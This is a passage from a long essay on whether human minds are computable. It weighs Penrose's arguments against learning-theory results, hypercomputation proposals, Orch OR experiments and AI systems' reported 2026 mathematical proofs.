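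The results so far mildly support the view that ordinary computation is enough, because ordinary equations have reproduced some well-understood circuits. Penrose could reply that worms don't do mathematics. But worm neurons also contain microtubules, so if an uncomputable process in microtubules affected how neurons fire in general, a worm would be an easy place to look for it.

### Programs that nobody wrote

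The other part of the case rests on artificial neural networks rather than on copying brains. A trained network is an algorithm in the strict sense, because it consists of a long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them, which a person with enough time could carry out with pencil and paper. Nobody chose the numbers, but the training program that adjusted them is also an algorithm, so these networks are "non-algorithmic" only in the weak sense that nobody wrote them.

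Several opponents in earlier sections base their arguments on things they say programs can't do, such as telling which facts matter in a messy situation or coping with a problem that nobody has defined properly. Freelance work often requires both. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

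Each project a program completes successfully is one that didn't require anything beyond what a program can do. This reasoning applies only to those projects, and nearly three fifths still came out worse than the professional's version. The index also leaves out physical work. But a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier anywhere near the 2025 level.

AI looks less capable in programming work inside an AI company. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Jaeger could say he predicted this, since people are still defining the problems. A more mundane explanation is that the agents aren't yet reliable enough on long jobs. The figure fits both explanations, and seeing whether it falls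 as the agents improve would be more informative.

None of this does much to refute Penrose, because his claim is about understanding. But as programs do more, it gets harder to name a practical task that requires the kind of understanding he has in mind.

### AI-by-Learning

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by which claim the skeptic denies: that human-level language is computable, that a computer could produce it fast enough, that a machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a network could represent it, or that it is computation at all. A surprising number of these doubts are about learning, even when they sound broader.

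*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that some program behaves as people do. It uses a theorem about learning to argue that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. The data contain no errors and no bias, and she can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Her task is called AI-by-Learning:

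*Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A, no longer than K, such that with probability at least δ(n),*

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here, s is a situation written as n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the success rate of blind guessing. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but for large n they must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

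The standard is deliberately very low. Suppose a person might give any of 10 replies out of a possible 1,000, so that guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program that succeeded 1.01% of the time would meet the standard, and the learning method would need to find such a program in only one out of 10,000 attempts.

### The Ingenia Theorem

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. For an input of size 100, n^3 is a million, while an exponential function such as 2^n is about 10^30.

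NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. An example is whether a large, partly filled sudoku grid has a solution, since a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most theorists think no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved, so calling an NP-hard problem intractable depends on an assumption. Because Dr. Ingenia's method may use chance, her case needs the slightly stronger assumption that random choices don't make all NP problems easy either.

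The proof borrows a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, and receives a number k. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- Some fast program of length at most k always predicts y from x.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

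The solver has to say which of the two possibilities is true. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the second allows an advantage over guessing of only about 10^-30. Telling a perfect rule from almost pure chance can be hard because a short rule can produce data that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know it. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would solve this one too:

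1. Suppose a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run M many times on samples from this case. Each run produces a program.
4. Test every program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
5. If it does clearly better than one half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

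If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce one that beats guessing by at least ε(n), and about 1/ε(n)^2 test samples are enough to detect the difference. If no program can beat chance, no program of the allowed length will be right noticeably more than half the time. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so M would give a fast method for solving an NP-hard problem. If there is no such method, M doesn't exist.

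They conclude from this that any AI that engineers make in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human are "decoys" that stricter tests will expose. They apply the same reasoning to language or perception alone. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help either, because anyone who could quickly make the pieces and join them would have solved the whole problem quickly.

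### Guerzhoy's reply

The reduction is valid for the problem it describes, but Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this problem isn't the one that interests AI engineers. A version of his reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

He first argues that the proof has an absurd consequence. The only fact it uses about people is that their behaviour comes from a distribution a computer can sample efficiently. One could therefore replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks have been doing that since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning a trivial task, telling images with an average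 brightness below 128 from brighter ones on a scale of 0 to 255. He adds this example in case someone suspects that ImageNet really is intractable and the networks were lucky.

The mistake is that D has two meanings. In Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of things people actually do, but in step 2 of the reduction, it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and M must learn from it. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those artificial data, in which case step 3 produces nothing useful and there is no contradiction. The appendix to the theorem requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof works, but it then shows that no method efficiently learns every learnable-looking pattern, and computer scientists have known versions of that since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

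Guerzhoy compares this to a confusion about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is hard in general (it is NP-complete), but a computer can quickly solve any list in which every condition involves at most two variables. The hardness of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

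Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. But this restriction excludes far too little, as Guerzhoy has replied. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess and natural images have a layered structure, whereas a distribution that meets the restriction can consist of gibberish, or of the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

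He leaves open whether the proof can be repaired, but he thinks any repair would have to overcome three obstacles. The most basic is the need for a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Without one, nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning that behaviour.

Picking out a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn may not avoid this. People can follow algorithms, so the data may include the results of algorithms that no learner could work out. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, so if the data include the paper, the steps are available to the learner. Without the paper, the task may become impossible for the uninteresting reason that information is hidden from the learner, as when someone encrypts a message with a secret random key. It's also doubtful that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. If they mostly use known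 ones, the code may already be in the training data.

The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, but one can be far better on a particular kind of problem. For example, networks that apply the same small filter across a whole image learn well from photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. There may be no bias that suits human behaviour equally well, or people may never find it, but a proof of impossibility would have to show one or the other.

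Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty of making human-like AI. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every efficiently sampled distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. He does not claim the opposite result, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

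His reply seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds. Language models illustrate the point even more directly than ImageNet does, because predicting the next word of human writing is very close to AI-by-Learning. The situation is the text so far, and the behaviour is what the writer put next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, a blind guess is right once in 100,000 tries, and current models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, but these models plainly meet it on this task. Intractability is about growth, so they might still fail in longer and more complicated situations, but more preceding text usually makes the next word easier to predict.

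Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not settle whether general intelligence can be built, because it would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour. A system could do the full range of human tasks in ways that no person would, and people emulating a brain could work from its wiring as well as its outputs.

### How learners get by without solving hard problems

Some of what people do may well depend on processes that are infeasible to work out from examples. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow suggests why this needn't stop a learner. He distinguishes distributions that an efficient program can sample from a narrower class, for which it can also calculate the probability of each outcome. Training data often come from the wider class, or from something more complex still, but the trained models belong to the narrower one. The blog Computational Complexity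 (2026) explains that a language model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, and that these can be used to calculate the probability of a whole passage.

A cipher shows how this helps. Someone with the key can produce coded messages easily, but to everyone else they look like random letters. A learner that can't break the cipher can still assign roughly equal odds to every letter, which is as well as anyone without the key can do. It then uses its computing power on the parts of the text where it can find a pattern. People face the same limit, so a machine that does this isn't necessarily less capable than they are.

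Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) said that AI and other advances now deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would have brought, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. One would expect this if most of the problems people care about are much easier than the hardest ones of their kind.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If making such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe that such an unlikely event occurred.

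Evolution could have produced minds through ordinary computation even if van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is correct. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with size in the worst case, and evolution had to produce brains of only one approximate size, with billions of years and an entire planet available. Van Rooij and colleagues could also say that evolution never had to learn from samples of human behaviour, because there weren't any humans to sample. But in that case, their theorem doesn't rule out making a mind by some other search, and it leaves open how much computation that search would need.

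## Whether nature does anything a Turing machine cannot

The case for ordinary computation rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which must be false for Penrose to be right. If some physical process were uncomputable in the strong sense, a device might use it to solve the halting problem, and a brain might use it too. This is called hypercomputation. Nobody has built a hypercomputer, but several proposals are precise enough to check against known physics.

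Standard quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, although probably some of them much faster, as Borsten and Kim (2026) point out in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer step by step. The simulation soon needs an impractical amount of memory, but it is still an algorithm. A brain that worked like a quantum computer would therefore be computable too.

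### Infinitely many steps in one second

In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl described a machine that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in one second. Such a machine could solve the halting problem by running a program and switching on a lamp if the program stopped. After one second, the lamp would show whether the program ever halts.

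Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that a machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time either has no output or leads to a contradiction. Suppose it spends one second writing all the digits of π in the same place, each replacing the one before. The digit left at the end would have to be the last digit of π, which does not exist. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had pointed out in 1962 that a description of what happens during an infinite series of steps implies nothing about what is there afterwards. Müller argues that a computer needs some rule linking the two, because otherwise nobody can read its answer, and that this rule brings back the contradiction.

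This seems hasty in the case of the lamp, which changes at most once. One could adopt the rule that anything that stops changing before the end keeps its state. This rule gives the lamp a definite final state, but it doesn't apply to the digits of π, which never stop changing. Müller considers limiting the machine to cases like the lamp, but objects that a dark lamp would then have to be the effect of infinitely many steps. That consequence is odd but not contradictory.

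The bigger problem is that a machine's physical parts cannot work arbitrarily fast. By step 62, each step is too short for light to cross an atom, and infinitely many steps remain.

### A computer outside a black hole

Relativity allows another scheme, in which the computer runs at its normal speed. Clocks on different paths through spacetime can record different amounts of time between the same two events. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer could run forever by its own clock while an observer receives every signal it ever sends within a finite time on theirs. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that the gain comes from the shape of spacetime.

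Someone falling into an idealised rotating black hole could solve a case of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. The black hole has an outer horizon, from which nothing returns, and an inner one. Before jumping in, a programmer sets a computer outside to run the program and send a flash of light if it stops. By the time she reaches the inner horizon, light from the entire infinite future outside has caught up with her. If she hasn't seen the flash by then, the program never halts. She can't send the answer back to anyone outside.

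Uncomputable laws are not needed for this. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody explain this to me?* lists four assumptions that together would rule out hypercomputation:

- The laws of physics are computable.
- They cover everything that happens.
- The state of all space at one moment fixes the state at every other moment.
- Knowing that state to finite precision is enough.

Penrose denies that the laws of physics are computable. In the black-hole scheme, the laws are computable but not deterministic, because what happens beyond the inner horizon does not follow from the state of the universe at any one moment.

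Borsten and Kim find that quantum effects spoil the scheme. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, so the hole would disappear after a finite time. It might survive if it had some kind of charge that it could not lose, but several conjectures about quantum gravity exclude this. The programmer's friends could instead maintain the hole by surrounding it with radiation as warm as its own, but the computer would then have to sit in that radiation. It might last extremely long, but over an infinite time a particle energetic enough to destroy it would almost certainly hit it. The scheme also works in classical theory in anti-de Sitter space, a negatively curved universe, but with quantum effects a computer heading for the edge of that space is exposed to a constant temperature and eventually burns up.

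They also derive a general limit on gaining time by relativity. Let α be the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. In flat space, the observer gains most by accelerating steadily while the computer coasts, as in the twin paradox, where the travelling twin ages less. But an accelerating observer also meets heat radiation, an effect named after the physicist William Unruh. For an observer who can survive a temperature T for a time τ,

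ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature and for one second, the right-hand side is about 10^14, so the computer could gain a factor of e^(10^14). The observer would have to withstand nearly 10^22 times the Earth's gravity to get it. This is an absurdly generous limit, but it is finite, and no finite speed-up solves the halting problem. A program that hasn't stopped by the time the computer is destroyed might have stopped one step later.

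A single plunge into a black hole could exceed this limit, though only by a finite amount. To show that nobody can do this repeatedly, Borsten and Kim rely on another proposed principle, that anyone trying to cross the inner horizon is burnt up. Their argument is therefore strong but not a proof. It also covers only speed-ups from relativity and unusual ways of storing memory, so it does not address Penrose's proposal about the brain.

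### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann's proposal looks more like a brain. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, describes a network of finitely many simple neurons, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each neuron adds up the other neurons' values and the current input, multiplied by fixed weights:

x_i(t + 1) = σ(Σ a_ij x_j(t) + Σ b_ij u_j(t) + c_i).

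Here, x_j is the value of neuron j and u_j is an input. The function σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

The network's computing power depends on the kind of numbers used for the weights a, b and c. With whole numbers, it is only as powerful as a machine with a fixed, finite memory, according to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018). With fractions, it is as powerful as a Turing machine, and Siegelmann and her colleagues found that 886 neurons are enough for a universal one. With arbitrary real numbers, which may have endless digits that follow no rule, it can compute more than a Turing machine, and in polynomial time it computes exactly the class called P/poly.

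P/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time when given a hint that is the same for all inputs of the same length. The hint can grow only polynomially with the input's length, but it need not be computable. In one version of the halting problem, the input is a row of n ones and the question is whether the nth program halts. There is only one such input of each length, so a one-bit hint is enough to answer it. This version is therefore in P/poly even though it is uncomputable.

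In the network, the advice is in the weights. Take a weight whose binary digits answer the halting problem, like the bias of the special coin described earlier. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, so by doubling repeatedly and removing the whole part, the network can bring up any digit it wants. (The real construction spaces the digits out a little, because the neurons can't make sharp cuts.)

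Doubling also doubles any error. Reading the hundredth digit requires a weight accurate to about one part in 10^30. The best atomic clocks are accurate to roughly one part in 10^18, or 60 binary digits, and a weight with 60 correct digits is equivalent to a table of 60 answers. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1996) that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such networks to finite automata, machines with a fixed memory, which are weaker than a laptop with unlimited storage. The assumption of perfect precision without noise therefore fails. Siegelmann accepts that some kinds of noise remove the networks' extra power. In her model, that power survives noise that acts like a coin flip if the coin's bias is itself a suitable uncomputable number, but the same problem then applies to the bias.

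She answers the objection about precision by saying that planets move according to the exact strength of gravity, whether or not anyone can measure it. That may be true, but one of her own theorems weakens the reply. The result after q steps depends only on a number of leading digits in each weight that is roughly proportional to q. So for any finite run, a network with rational weights would behave in exactly the same way, and the infinite digits would matter only if the network ran forever.

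The logician Martin Davis made a simpler objection in a mailing-list message, *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002). He argued that Siegelmann's weights are effectively inputs, so "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". The network solves the halting problem only if someone has already put the answers into a weight. Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had said that the network's inputs are finite and ordinary, that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly, and that he wasn't claiming anyone could build such a network. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Davis was objecting to the subtitle of Siegelmann's book, *Beyond the Turing Limit*, and he seems right about that.

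Siegelmann has one idea that might answer this objection. The network needs only a few more digits at each step, so it could learn them as it runs instead of having them put in beforehand. But if a computable learning rule works out the digits from computable data, the weight is computable and so is everything the network does. If the digits come from chance events, they are uncomputable but, like the coin flips discussed earlier, don't help answer any particular question. The network would have to learn from something in its surroundings that was already uncomputable in a useful way.

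Many other proposals have the same gap. *Practical intractability* (2012) observes that they often rest on the trivial insight that if a physical process generates something uncomputable, a machine could use that process.

One version avoids the need for infinite precision. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with n states takes before halting, among those that halt. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Anyone who knew a number at least as large as S(n) could settle the halting problem for these n-state machines by running each for that many steps. So, as *Hypercomputation* explains, nature would only have to contain some quantity that always grows faster than S(n), which no computable function does. But it would be hard to know that the quantity would stay ahead forever, and using it would soon be impossible, because S(6) is already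 larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it.

None of this proves hypercomputation impossible. Müller thinks it prudent to stay agnostic about cleverer designs. Davis was convinced that brains are machines, but *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work, records that even he asked whether we can "utterly exclude" a new development that would make an uncomputable quantity physically real.

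### Could anyone recognise a hypercomputer?

In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) ask how anyone could check a hypothetical claim by visitors from another planet that a sealed box they handed over solves the halting problem. One wrong answer would refute the claim, but no finite number of right answers could prove it, because an ordinary program can contain any finite list of answers.

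The box's individual answers can also be hard to check, because a tester needs a proof to confirm that a program never halts. No computable rule can give an upper limit on the length of proofs needed for an uncomputable problem. If one could, a program could solve the problem by searching all the proofs up to that limit.

For some hard problems, a weak tester can check a much stronger device without following its reasoning. Suppose the device reports that two networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The tester secretly picks one, scrambles it, and has the device identify which one it was. If the two networks are the same, the device can only guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. Such tests are powerful, but they work only for problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and enough time, so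 they can't certify an answer to the halting problem in general.

Leitsch and colleagues suggest one sign that would at least be suspicious. The testers could give the box questions whose answers they had already proved, some with short proofs and some with very long ones. If the box always answered correctly and took no longer on the questions with long proofs, it would be behaving unlike any known proof-finding program. That still wouldn't be a verification. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* reduces the difficulty to the problem of induction, that no number of observed cases guarantees the next one.

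An uncomputable quantity in nature might also look like noise. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Its first n binary digits are enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. The method is to run all programs in rotation, adding up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the total matches those n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will run forever. On one standard machine, 3,484 bits of Ω would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But the digits of Ω are provably random, so a physicist who found them in nature would probably record them as noise.

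In *Deflating Hypercomputation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a computer must be something an observer can use to get the values they want, and that no scheme for hypercomputation proposed so far is usable in this way. This does not refute Penrose, because a brain might use an uncomputable process without anyone checking its answers. But the evidence for such a process would have to come through a well-tested physical theory, as he recognises.

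### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Penrose's own candidate is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which he developed in the 1990s with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. His reason for looking for uncomputable physics is the Gödel argument, but the theory makes claims about brain cells that scientists can examine separately. It works roughly like this:

1. Microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, consist of a repeating unit called tubulin. Parts of each tubulin have a positive and a negative end, and these dipoles can be in two arrangements at once, as quantum theory allows. The theory may use the spins of particles in a similar way.
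2. Many tubulins join in a single shared quantum state, which may extend into neighbouring neurons.
3. Mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places at once would also put spacetime into two shapes at once. Penrose thinks this is unstable and collapses by itself into one shape after a time of about τ = ħ/E_G, where E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements.
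4. An uncomputable influence built into the fine structure of spacetime selects the result, which standard quantum theory leaves to chance.
5. The result affects how the neurons fire, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. Proteins attached to the microtubules tune the process, which is why the theory calls it "orchestrated".

Hameroff links the collapses to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, so each would take about 25 milliseconds. Penrose's formula would then give an E_G of about 4 × 10^-33 joules, roughly a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule in the body. The larger the superposition, the sooner it would collapse.

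Only the fourth step implies that the mind is uncomputable, and it is much less developed than the others. There is a formula for when the collapse happens but none for how the outcome is selected. Someone could accept all the other steps, assume that chance selects the outcome, and conclude that the brain is strange but entirely computable.

### How long quantum states last in the brain

Penrose's new law would apply only if the shared quantum state survived until gravity collapsed it. In a warm cell, water molecules and charged atoms constantly collide with their surroundings, and each collision tends to destroy a superposition before that can happen. This process, called decoherence, would leave an ordinary random result.

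The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10^-13 seconds. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that he had analysed his own model rather than Orch OR. The two superposed arrangements are far closer together in Orch OR than the 24 nanometres Tegmark had assumed. After correcting this and some other assumptions, they calculated a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

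Their correction seems reasonable, and it raises the estimate by a factor of at least a hundred million. But 25 milliseconds is still 250 to 2,500 times longer than their figure. To close that gap, they suggested that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might block the disturbance, or that the microtubules' structure might correct errors as a quantum computer does. Nobody has shown that either happens in a living neuron.

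Other critics doubt that the required states form at all. In 2009 the chemist Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues calculated that microtubules could support only a weak form of condensate, a state in which many molecules vibrate together. They found no evidence for the type Hameroff was then relying on. The same year Laura McKemmish and colleagues argued that the parts of tubulin supposed to switch between two states could not do so. Penrose and Hameroff disputed some of this and revised many details in 2014, but kept the core of the theory.

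### What the experiments have found

Experiments have since weakened the old objection that biological tissue is too warm and wet for interesting quantum effects. In 2024 researchers reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, a component of tubulin and many other proteins. In superradiance, many molecules absorb and emit light together instead of one by one. Gregory Scholes and Aarat Kalra used lasers to excite tubulin and found that the energy travelled farther along microtubules than expected, but not when they added anaesthetics. Tuszyński's group found that anaesthetics shorten the time microtubules take to re-emit trapped light.

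Critics reply that these experiments used purified proteins and far more ultraviolet light than a brain contains. Cells also contain ferritin, an iron-storing protein that binds to microtubules and suppresses the effect. The extra distance in the laser experiment might have an ordinary explanation, because even classical diffusion is complicated in such materials.

In 2024 a group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took over a minute longer to lose consciousness. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. But microtubules help move materials around the cell and maintain its shape, so a drug that changes them could affect consciousness without any quantum effect.

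In 2022 Italian physicists reported a separate test of the collapse itself. They had looked for the faint radiation that particles should give off under a related theory by Lajos Diósi, and had not found it. Penrose's original version predicts no such radiation, so this kind of experiment can neither rule it out nor support it.

Even if every disputed result held up, the results would be evidence for quantum effects in cells, not for uncomputability. Superradiance follows from standard quantum theory, and the 2024 team worked out the effect theoretically before measuring it, which they could hardly have done if it were uncomputable. The rat experiment concerns what microtubules do. A direct confirmation of gravitational collapse would show when superpositions end but not how nature selects the outcome. To support Penrose's claim, experimenters would have to find that the outcomes depart from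 the usual quantum probabilities and that the departures fit a specific law that no program can follow, but they have no such law to test.

### Undecidable questions in physics

A recent argument tries to reach uncomputable physics from logic alone, without any claims about neurons. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, reason as follows:

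1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with finitely many axioms, strong enough for arithmetic, from which spacetime itself would follow.
2. By Gödel's theorem, such a system leaves some truths unproved. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, it can't define truth for its own statements. By a theorem of Chaitin's, statements above a certain complexity are beyond it.
3. The missing truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
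4. Physics therefore needs "non-algorithmic understanding". They represent this by a predicate T that marks statements as true, with axioms that no program could list.
5. A simulation is an algorithm and would leave these truths out, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

They support the third step with real results. For example, no algorithm can decide for every quantum material whether it has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb its lowest state.

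Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that being unable to prove something about a process does not stop anyone from running it. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down, but a computer can still apply the rules step by step without answering that question. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need to identify a physical process that has to solve an undecidable problem to reach its next state.

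This reply seems right, and it fits their best examples. The result about energy gaps concerns infinitely large materials, whereas a computer can calculate the gap of any finite piece to any accuracy, given enough time. These results do refute the "super-bold" version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, but building a mind requires only the bold version. A real exception would look like Penrose's imaginary universe, where each step depends on the answer to a case of the halting problem.

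The second step also misstates Chaitin's theorem. The theorem limits what a system can prove about complexity, but it does not make every complex statement unprovable. If x is a number with a million random digits, "x = x" is a very complex statement by the argument's measure, but any system for arithmetic can prove it in one line.

Redden makes one mistake, which is to say that it is "due to the Church-Turing thesis" that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable. The thesis can't be the reason, because the dispute is about whether its physical version is true. His main argument doesn't need the thesis. That argument shows only that Faizal and colleagues have not proved the universe to be non-computable, not that the universe is computable.

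Their paper gives Penrose little independent support either, because it cites Lucas and Penrose for the claim that people can grasp truths no algorithm can reach. Doubts about the Gödel argument therefore apply to this paper too. They suggest that the brain gets this ability from quantum collapse, as in Orch OR.

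## What AI's mathematical proofs show about uncomputable insight

Nobody has found an uncomputable process in the brain, so the case for one still rests mainly on mathematics. Lucas and Penrose chose mathematical insight as their example because it seemed to let people do something no Turing machine could. In 2026, AI models began to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which tests that impression about as directly as possible.

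### The proofs of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts how the researcher Lijie Chen gave the problem to an internal OpenAI model in May. From a single prompt, the model produced a several-page argument that Erdős was wrong, and experts checked the argument and found it correct. The argument gives sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10^-38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

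In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test, another polynomial map can undo it.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes below a million, but there are 78,498. Under the hypothesis, this kind of gap never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

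After working with Claude for months, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people also run important proofs through separately written checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

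The proof passed verification within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted it. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed the same kinds of check.

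By then Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had treated VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### What the proofs test

None of this contradicts Penrose's formal claim that no single system captures everything people can come to see. His claim never required that machines be unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so a program that listed theorems would have reached it eventually.

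"Eventually" could be far too long to wait, though. Even if each of the 76,000 lines had only ten characters, and each character had only ten possible values, there would be 10^760,000 texts to try. So the programs did not find their proofs by trying every possible text. Feferman based his doubts about machines on the heuristics and inspiration that mathematicians use to narrow the search, but programs now have a way to narrow it too, at least on these problems.

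If an uncomputable ingredient were important in mathematics, one would expect machines without it to stall at hard research problems. In practice, that expectation has failed. Aaronson wrote in May, half in jest, that AI mathematicians might soon hit a wall for lack of Penrose and Hameroff's microtubules, but that either way "we're going to find out empirically before very long". The Riemann proof came less than six months later.

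The Riemann hypothesis is a particularly good test because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky added that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

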